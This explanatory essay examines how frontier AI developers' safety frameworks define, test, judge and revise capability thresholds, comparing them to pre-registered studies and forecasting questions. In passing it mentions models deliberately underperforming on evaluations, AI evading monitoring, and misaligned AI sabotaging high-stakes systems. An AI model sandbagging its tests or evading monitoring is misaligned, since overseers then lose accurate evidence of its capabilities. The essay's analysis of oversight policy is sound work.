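# Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety frameworks as criteria fixed in advance

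## Safety frameworks as commitments made in advance

A safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds advanced AI models names the dangerous capabilities it is watching for and states what it will do if a model turns out to have one. Three leading developers have published one: Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework), and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). Their central promises are if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take measures Y if a model can do X. The developer makes the promise before any of its models can do X. A company that waited until the dangerous model existed would already know what it would have to give up to follow the rule when it chose the rule.

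### One clause and its five parts

OpenAI's rule on the most dangerous hacking abilities, in its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), is a good example. The framework tracks three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can, with tools but without human help, find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. If a model meets either criterion, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that a Critical model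 needs. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that one of its models had met the threshold.

The rule takes up a few lines of a table, but applying it also requires material from elsewhere in the framework.

The capability threshold is the written description of what the model must be able to do. Here it depends on words like "many" and "hardened", for which OpenAI gave no numbers.

OpenAI uses automated evaluations to test whether a model may have reached a capability threshold. For each evaluation, it fixes an indicative threshold beforehand, which is a score it will treat as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. It can follow up with "deep dives", in which experts try to draw the capability out by hand or outside evaluators run their own studies. The testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and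 with the best supporting software available, since a determined attacker would try about as hard. OpenAI promised in the framework to set indicative thresholds, but it did not publish the cybersecurity scores there.

The determination is the formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold. An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results and can find that the model has reached the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. The test scores don't bind the group, because OpenAI also allows for "holistic judgment" over all the evidence. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and may do so without consulting the group. A committee of the board can review what happened, and the board can reverse the decision.

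The required response is a halt. OpenAI must stop until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but in April 2025 it had not yet written that standard, so it will set the condition for its own restart. Specifying the safeguards would not be enough by itself, since OpenAI separately requires that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, and the chief executive decides.

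OpenAI can also amend the framework, which it describes as a living document and reviews at least once a year. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and sends the leadership a recommendation, as it does on other matters. When OpenAI published its rule for Critical models, it also wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

### Where the frameworks came from

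Clauses of this kind are recent. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). A week later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published the general proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on the idea.

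According to METR, a developer should state what level of capability its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would cover limits, protections, evaluations that give early warning, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability. Accountability matters most here, and it includes third-party critique and ways for outsiders to check that the developer is keeping its word. METR also asked that changes to the policy not happen "in a rushed or opaque way", so the concern about developers changing their own commitments is as old as the frameworks.

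Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. The first version described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail and deliberately left the higher levels for later. Anthropic compared the exercise to building an airplane while flying it, because the higher levels concerned systems that nobody had built, and predicted that definitions written in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time".

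OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework, marked "Beta", for grading models from low to critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. The Critical cybersecurity threshold first appeared in this document, in somewhat different words. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them.

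Google DeepMind published its framework in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The framework named Critical Capability Levels and listed a range of possible safeguards, but did not yet tie particular safeguards to particular levels. The company would match them case by case, and said it meant to supply the mapping in a later version. Compared with OpenAI's five-part clause, the framework still left the required response mostly unspecified. Anthropic's higher levels also had gaps.

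Committing to thresholds in advance became close to an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether their models had breached them. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme circumstances, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. The companies were to take input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate.

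Karnofsky's essay gave the clearest rationale for "if-then commitments", a term it took from another paper. People disagree a great deal about whether AI will become catastrophically dangerous soon, late or never, but they can still agree on a conditional promise. Someone who expects the dangerous capability next year will expect the promise to take effect then, and someone who never expects it will think the promise requires little beyond some testing. METR had made the same argument a year earlier. The argument only works if both people still agree on what the "if" means when the time comes, so Karnofsky tried to give a specific example. The worrying model would be one that could advise a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and give that person a better than 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging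 weapon. The example doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic, as Carnegie Endowment acknowledges in a note.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to be enough for long. He thought their success would probably depend on qualified outside auditors and, eventually, on regulation.

### Pre-registration and resolution criteria

Scientists who run experiments and forecasters who want their predictions scored have also had to write down in advance what will count as an answer.

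Suppose a team of scientists gives patients a drug that has no effect and records twenty outcomes, such as sleep, weight and blood pressure. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time. If the twenty outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the significant result is for sleep and the team writes its paper as though it had set out to study sleep, the paper will mislead readers even though the number it reports is accurate.

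A team can go wrong by choosing either its hypothesis or its analysis after seeing the data. In the analysis, it might drop a few odd patients, look only at those over sixty, or stop recruiting in the week when the result looks best. This can happen without dishonesty, because each choice can seem sensible on its own once the team has seen the data.

The remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan with a public registry before the results are in. The plan states the hypothesis, the main outcome, the number of participants and the statistical test. Medicine adopted pre-registration first, when leading journals began requiring it for clinical trials in 2005, and psychologists took it up in the following decade.

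The date matters because the value of the plan lies entirely in its having come first, and a registry run by somebody else makes the date hard to fake. The method has to be in the plan along with the prediction, since "the drug will help" is compatible with all twenty outcomes and "the drug will lower systolic blood pressure at twelve weeks" is compatible with one. And then plans go wrong for ordinary reasons: a machine breaks, or half the participants drop out. Pre-registration does not forbid the researchers to change course. It does ask them to disclose the deviation and give the reason, so that a reader can compare the two versions and decide how much to discount the result. (Researchers do not always comply, and some depart from their plans without telling anyone.)

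Forecasters face the narrower problem of questions too vague to settle. Two people can bet on opposite sides of "Will London have an extreme heatwave this summer?" and still be arguing in October about who won. A resolution criterion prevents this by fixing in advance what will settle the question. For example, the answer might be yes if the national weather service publishes a reading of 40 °C or more from the station at Heathrow Airport before 1 September. A careful criterion also covers what happens if the instrument fails.

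Somebody then has to read the figure and declare the result. Forecasting platforms call this person the resolver, and the arrangement works best when the resolver has no money or reputation at stake. However carefully the author drafts a criterion, some case will arise that its wording does not quite cover, and a resolver with a stake would judge that case in their own favour.

Decision analysts check wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly, but could not read the questioner's mind, could answer it without asking what it meant. The Heathrow question passes, but OpenAI's Critical clause does not entirely. A clairvoyant who saw every exploit the model will ever build would still have to ask how many systems make "many" and how much defence makes a system "hardened".

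### The framework clause beside its two relatives

| | Registered study | Forecasting question | OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The hypothesis and main outcome | The event, with a deadline | Two written descriptions of hacking ability |
| Test | The analysis plan | A data source that the question names | Automated evaluations with indicative thresholds, then deep dives |
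| Determination | Researchers, whom reviewers and readers can check | A resolver, ideally without a stake | The chief executive or a designee, on an internal group's advice |
| Required response | None beyond reporting the result | Scores or payouts | A halt to further development |
| Power to amend | Researchers, while the registry keeps the original | The platform | OpenAI's leadership |

In all three cases, somebody commits to a wording before knowing the result, publicly enough that others can compare the result with it. This protects against the temptation to decide what one meant after seeing what happened. Anthropic, at least, also keeps a dated public record. It lists eight versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026, with effective dates, and for several of them a marked-up comparison with the previous version.

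The analogy is weaker for the required response. A study ends in a finding and a forecasting question in a yes or no, but a framework clause ends in an action that can be very expensive. A researcher whose hypothesis fails may lose a publication, whereas a developer whose model meets a Critical threshold has to stop work on what may be its most valuable product. Because nearly all of that expense follows from finding that the threshold has been met, there is pressure to find that it has not.

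Because each threshold has an action attached, a developer can also take the action without determining whether a model has passed the threshold. Registered studies have no counterpart to this. Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some of its models had clearly approached thresholds, and that it had put the safeguards in place even though it couldn't establish whether the models had passed them. This is good for safety, and probably what most people would want. But it leaves unanswered whether the models passed the thresholds, and Anthropic conceded that this uncertainty made its case weak when it tried to persuade others to act.

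The second difference is that a developer can influence the result. Forecasters cannot change the thermometer reading at Heathrow, and where participants can affect an outcome, the usual response is to bar them from betting on it, as sports leagues do with their players. A developer trains the model, chooses when to test it and decides how much effort to put into drawing out its capabilities. Some of this influence serves the framework's purpose, as when a company sees a threshold approaching and removes the dangerous knowledge from its model. But weak testing also produces a low score, without reducing the danger. As the Carnegie Endowment points out, a model that seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts or with better tools, so testers will find it only if they try hard.

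In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities, such as letting it make several attempts and keeping the best one. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. Outsiders had little evidence besides that assurance, though they would have had even less without the disclosure.

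Finally, the developer can legally rewrite the clause. A researcher can amend a registered plan, but the registry keeps the original and the paper's readers can ask about the change. If a platform moved the Heathrow figure to 41 °C in late August, its users would protest. A framework, by contrast, is the company's own policy, and nobody who relied on the old wording has an obvious right to hold the company to it. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks, as Anthropic notes, but developers still mostly choose the thresholds themselves.

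The same review from October 2024 contains a small example. Anthropic had promised to run its evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It disclosed the lapse, explained that the extra days had improved the tests, and lengthened the interval to six months. Each step was reasonable, and a researcher who reported a deviation so plainly would deserve credit, but Anthropic was relaxing a deadline it had itself missed.

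The clauses should be open to revision. Anthropic and OpenAI both warned in 2023 that they were guessing about systems that did not exist, and a company that stuck to a bad guess on principle could end up guarding against the wrong thing. But a developer learns most about whether a threshold makes sense when it has a model close to it, which is also when the threshold's requirements are about to become burdensome, so good and bad reasons for revising it tend to arise together.

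A developer's announcement that a new model has not reached a threshold is weaker evidence the more likely the developer is to miss or explain away a real crossing. Suppose, for illustration, that you think it equally likely that the model has or has not reached the threshold, and that the developer never raises a false alarm. If the developer would miss or explain away one real crossing in ten, the announcement should lower your estimate that the model has reached the threshold from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If it would miss or explain away six in ten, your estimate should fall only to about 38 percent. The announcement would read the same in both cases. The difference depends on how the developer worded the threshold, how hard it tested, who judged the results and whether the wording had changed in the meantime.

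A company's announcement that its model has crossed a capability threshold is easier to believe than an announcement that it has not, because it seems to go against the company's interest. But news of an alarmingly capable model can also attract customers, and the required response may have become less burdensome since the company first wrote it down. It is therefore unclear how much an outsider can learn from either verdict when the same company writes the criterion, runs the test, judges the result and can amend the rule.

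## How a written threshold becomes a yes or a no

Before OpenAI can apply its rules to a model, it has to turn a sentence about what the model can do into tests, the tests into scores, and the scores into a verdict. People make judgments at each step, and OpenAI wrote down only some of them in its April 2025 framework. (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the text, so some of its wording may not last.)

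### From a description to a score

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic technical background) that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could do using the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can't let people try to build a weapon to see whether a model helps them, so it uses proxy tests. Experts wrote test questions on five stages of the process, from the first idea to release, and OpenAI also checks whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

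A model that does well on those questions probably makes a novice more dangerous, but OpenAI didn't say how large an increase would meet the threshold. The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that readers can't tell whether the threshold concerns a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices or one that enables all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between a hundred people and a million. Two careful test designers could set very different cutoffs from the same sentence.

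That cutoff is OpenAI's indicative threshold. Unless OpenAI publishes the number or deposits it with someone else beforehand, outsiders can't confirm that it stayed the same after the results came in.

OpenAI also decides which models to test and when. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, internal agents that substantially extend what its models can do, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model still in training could already pose a severe risk, the company picks a checkpoint to test.

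The result also depends on how hard the testers try. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The same critic objected that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer. With such a buffer, a model that scored 52 against a cutoff of 60 would count as having crossed it if the testers thought better tools might add 10 points. OpenAI promised to take the uncertainty into account but specified no margin. It mentioned a conservative upper bound only for models that deliberately underperform on tests.

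### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI's framework does not make clear whether the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has not crossed the threshold despite a high score. Read strictly, it cannot, because the framework describes a negative finding only when no automated test reached its cutoff. A looser reading would allow it under the "holistic judgment" clause, which lets the group discount a result from a badly built test.

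OpenAI lets the group decide whether and when to order a deep dive, even if automated tests indicate that a model may have reached a Critical threshold. It also doesn't specify what a deep dive would have to find to settle whether the model had reached that threshold.

There is a decent case for this much discretion. A committee bound by the score might halt a project because of a bug in the grading software. It would also have to pass a model that fell one point short, even if experts had just watched it break into a well-defended system. But outsiders see the verdict, not how much weight the committee gave each piece of evidence. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first launch under the 2025 text, it reported in one sentence the group's finding that neither model reached High in any area, and then described the evaluations.

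The framework also has no option for an undecided verdict, although OpenAI has needed one. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. Some weeks later, it decided that Astra did have that ability.

Forecasters who write questions about these thresholds avoid the vagueness by asking about company reports. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) asks when OpenAI will first report that a system has reached High or Critical. In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated about a 31 percent chance of a reported crossing of Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated machine-learning research before the end of 2027. Two outsiders can easily agree on whether a company has made a report, but the question is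 then about the report rather than the model, so the answer is still no if a model crosses the threshold and the company never reports it.

### OpenAI's fivefold rule

The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are especially hard to resolve. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research, which a model can meet in either of two ways. One is to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase that OpenAI doesn't explain further. The other is a measured speed-up, in which the model causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time. Meeting the threshold requires the same halt as Critical hacking ability.

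Two outsiders applying the speed-up test with full access to OpenAI's records would first need to know how long the step from o1 to o3 took. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December, then announced o3 on 20 December and released it on 16 April 2025. The step took about 14 weeks if measured from preview to announcement, 19 from full release to full release, and 31 from preview to full release. One fifth of each is roughly three, four and six weeks, respectively. OpenAI's example of four weeks suggests that it had the 19-week gap in mind, but it never fixed the dates. The outsiders would also have to decide whether a later pair of models differs by as much as o1 and o3 did, and OpenAI named no measure for that.

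Next they would have to interpret "several months". *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule would take effect far too late. It reads "several" as six and generously assumes that the speed-up would jump to fivefold and then stay there. Six months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to 30 months of progress, which the post rounds up to about three years, before OpenAI had to stop. On the same assumption, reading "several" as three months would give 15 months of progress, and reading it as nine would give 45.

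The waiting period guards against false alarms. With a new generation every four weeks, one lucky release could look like a trend, and a company would be reluctant to halt its main project over a fluke. But a halt should come before the danger, and at that speed five months' worth of ordinary progress happens during each month of confirmation. The superhuman-researcher test could be met sooner. The LessWrong writer dismissed it because there is little warning left once a model outdoes the best human researchers, and because OpenAI attached no benchmark to it.

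The same post raises a measurement problem. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, and gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. The writer suspected that a fivefold acceleration might be too small to detect given that uncertainty, which seems a little too strong. If the estimates for two periods each carried that much error, independently, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one of anywhere from about twofold to elevenfold. It would be clear that research had accelerated, but not whether it had reached OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI knows more about its own progress than outsiders do, which helps it judge whether it has reached the threshold but doesn't help anyone else do so.

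Even good measurements would leave the cause of the improvement uncertain. The threshold is met only if the model itself caused it, and OpenAI may have bought more chips and hired more researchers in the same months. OpenAI gave no method for separating the model's effect from the effects of these other changes.

### Anthropic's doubling rule

Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, which it reworded twice in 2026, most recently in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A model also meets it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean doubling its former rate, and the automation of research plausibly has a lot to do with the acceleration.

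"Double the rate" here means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", as though the company had trained with nine times the computing power. Two such years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold scale-up in a single year. Doubling nine to get 18 would set the threshold much too low, since an 18-fold scale-up in a year is only about 1.3 times the old pace.

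If effective scale normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, progress at *k* times the normal rate multiplies it by *g* to the power *k*. With *g* = 9, OpenAI's fivefold rule would correspond to growth of 9⁵, or roughly 59,000-fold, in a year, though OpenAI defined its rule by model generations and not by effective scale.

The threshold is also more demanding than the word "double" suggests. If computing power kept growing threefold a year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year to make up the rest of the 81-fold increase. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, and algorithms are the part of the work that AI researchers could most directly speed up. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

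Two outsiders could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the threshold had been met, because Anthropic named no particular index of "aggregate capabilities". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows how much the choice can matter. On Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models' scores began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, which is close to a doubling of the rate of progress. On METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete, the acceleration came in October of that year and was about 40 percent. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for good results, and no one could tell from either index alone whether AI had done the research.

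The baseline matters as much as the index. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, counting only periods when AI contributed little to the research. If the pace was 1 before April 2024 and 1.9 afterwards, an outsider looking for a doubling would look for a rate of 2 using the old pace as the baseline, or 3.8 using the new one. The higher figure fits the wording better if the faster period lasted three generations and AI contributed little during it. That second condition is close to what the threshold is meant to test.

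In a July update, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. For example, a chip shortage might halve the usual pace of progress while AI tools doubled it again, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress may not accelerate. The reasoning is fair, but it means a model could do much of Anthropic's research without meeting the acceleration test. Anthropic acknowledged in the same update that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

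Anthropic made the threshold easier to trigger by requiring only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed to report how much of its research is done by AI and how it allocates its computing power. Outsiders could base their arguments on these figures, especially if independent evaluators could check them, as Anthropic plans.

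Anthropic's rule is easier to resolve than OpenAI's because Anthropic wrote out the formula, set a minimum length for the baseline and ruled on a hard case in advance. But its threshold is lower, and with the same measurement error as before, an apparent doubling would be compatible with no speed-up or with one of more than fourfold. A developer that wants an early warning has to accept a threshold closer to the measurement error, and therefore more argument over whether a model has crossed it.

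### Rules with only a number in them

One response is to replace the verbal threshold with a number. The LessWrong writer proposed that OpenAI halt when a model's METR time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. The time horizon is the length of task at which the model has a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The writer estimated that a good researcher takes roughly two months to produce a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The writer admitted that the figure was somewhat arbitrary but thought a concrete commitment mattered more.

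Even this rule still needs to specify whether two months means working time or calendar time. Two months of work at 40 hours a week is about 350 hours, while two calendar months is about 1,460. At the pace the writer assumed, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months, it would take about seven months to grow from the first figure to the second. METR would also need tasks that take people months, and people willing to be timed doing them. These are practical problems that a drafter with enough money could solve.

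It is harder to know whether the number tracks the danger. A threshold can be precise enough that everyone who applies it gets the same answer, and still not be a valid measure of the danger. A model might complete half of all two-month programming tasks and still be poor at choosing which research to do. Or a company might run a hundred thousand copies of a model with a one-week horizon and speed up its research enormously without reaching the limit.

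OpenAI and Anthropic had a version of this argument in late 2026. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits on AI development in November, with perplexity as a common metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

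Pachocki suggested that each company commit not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Later that month, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

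Loss has advantages for a rule of this kind. It is a single number that a developer can compute on the raw model, before training it to refuse requests or behave like an assistant. Nobody has to judge whether an exploit was novel or whether a novice got meaningful help. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called loss a good candidate for one of the measures the field needs and credited OpenAI with publishing figures that were useful to its competitors.

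Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most fundamental is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns later, through reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some of the figures behind his argument, which compare loss with a general capability index.

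| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have been easy to apply, but it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

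Kaplan's second objection was that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the evaluation. His third was that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make models stronger. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights, and a common limit of 0.89 would mean something different at each company.

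There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can be an unsuitable measure for choosing between models. The result concerns picking the better model, not limiting a dangerous one, so Kaplan's examples are more relevant here.

Pachocki's and Kaplan's positions are closer than they may sound. Pachocki had proposed basing limits on loss together with other measurements, and Kaplan also wants several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would probably be more valid than loss alone. But if one measure passes its limit and the others don't, somebody has to decide which one should count, and the companies will again be relying on something like holistic judgment.

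### What a score can rule in or out

Even a well-chosen test misclassifies some models. Its sensitivity is the share of models over the threshold that it flags, and its specificity is the share of models under the threshold that it clears. OpenAI wants evaluations with few misses and few false alarms, but achieving both is hard, and the number of false alarms depends partly on how few models actually cross the threshold.

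This example uses invented numbers. Of 1,000 models that a developer might test, 200 have reached the threshold, so the chance that a given model has reached it is 20 percent before any testing. The test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent. It gives a high score to 180 of the 200 models that have reached the threshold and misses the other 20. Of the 800 that haven't reached it, the test gives a low score to 560 and a high score to 240.

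A low score is then quite reassuring, because only 20 of the 580 models that score below the cutoff have crossed the threshold, or about 3 percent. A high score is much less conclusive, because only 180 of the 420 high scorers have crossed, or about 43 percent. The test is much better at ruling out a crossing than at confirming one, which is sensible for a first screen. But after a high score, a developer could truthfully say that the model had more likely than not stayed below the threshold, even though there was a 43 percent chance that it was dangerous.

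A deep dive is supposed to help at this point. Suppose it catches 80 percent of real crossings and clears 90 percent of the other models, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the experts find the capability, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold rises from 43 percent to about 86 percent. If they don't, it falls to about 14 percent. Whether 14 percent counts as "not crossed" depends on how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

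Suppose that models in general improve until almost all of them do well on the first test. Specificity falls to 5 percent, so 760 of the 800 models that haven't crossed the threshold now score high. If sensitivity stays at 90 percent, the chance that a high-scoring model has crossed is 180 in 940, or about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent the developer started with. (It is slightly lower only because the example holds sensitivity fixed. On a real saturated test, sensitivity would probably rise too.) If sensitivity rose to 99 percent, a low score would still be good evidence of safety, but only 42 models in 1,000 would get one. The developer could no longer use the test to show that an ordinary model is safe, and a high score would not show that a model is dangerous.

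The verdict also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who initially gave the model an even chance of having crossed the threshold would still put the chance at about 12 percent after a low score on the original, unsaturated test, while the developer would put it at 3 percent. If "ruled out" meant a chance below 5 percent, the two would reach opposite verdicts from the same score without either making a mistake.

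### A checklist for a resolvable threshold

Someone drafting a threshold that outsiders could resolve alike would have to settle six things before testing began:

- The object tested. This means a named version of the model, with its tools, or the company's whole research programme if the rule is about the speed of progress.
- The conditions. How many attempts does the model get, with how much computing power, and have the testers removed its tendency to refuse?
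- The cutoff, with the test or index it applies to, the baseline if there is one, and a replacement in case the test saturates.
- The deadline for running the test and publishing a decision. A rule about sustained progress also needs a fixed period, such as 90 days, in place of "several months".
- The judge, whom the developer should name in advance, along with anyone who can overrule the decision.
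- The treatment of uncertainty. The drafter should state how likely a crossing must be before the required response applies, and what happens in the meantime if the evidence is inconclusive.

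## Changes to what a threshold says

Anthropic has revised its RSP eight times since September 2023. Six of those revisions changed a capability threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reworded their thresholds.

An edit clarifies a threshold if it settles on one of the meanings the old text allowed. A splitting edit turns one threshold into two so that the developer can attach different safeguards to each. An edit narrows a threshold if some model that would have met the old wording would not meet the new one, and widens it in the reverse case. A removal leaves no threshold for a model to meet. One edit can narrow a threshold in one respect and widen it in another, and a clarification effectively narrows the threshold for anyone who had read the old text more broadly.

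The clearest example of a clarification is a change of name, and few of the other edits are as easy to classify. In early 2026, Anthropic had a threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. By July it had renamed the threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing the description.

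### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for AI that does AI research more often than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024, when it also weakened an older one. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have needed the ASL-3 safeguards. The 2024 revision made this ability a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic explained that it had first wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought this level of ability needed ASL-3. A week after the revision, it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the lower ASL-2 standard.

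A model could meet the new research threshold by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic or by causing a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic quantified this acceleration as two years' growth in effective computing power within a single year. It estimated that effective computing power had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be about 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

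In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5 covered the ability to speed up the whole field. Any model that met the old threshold would have met at least one of the new ones, so the change by itself exempted no model. The split allowed Anthropic to set lower requirements for models that met only AI R&D-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, remained under ASL-2.

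In the same revision, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that capability thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The first upgrade came less than eight weeks later, with Claude Opus 4.

By early 2026, Anthropic's entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, had become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but conceded that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect without that threshold. It kept only the acceleration test, which covers a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024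 AI progress into a single year".

This change removed the threshold for a model that could do a junior researcher's job without doubling the pace of the field. Anthropic no longer had to determine whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which it had found very difficult, but it continued the work that AI R&D-4 would have required. That threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised such reports for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the determination. The February rewrite also introduced the sabotage threshold, which applies as soon as catastrophic sabotage is plausible, whether or not the model can replace a junior researcher.

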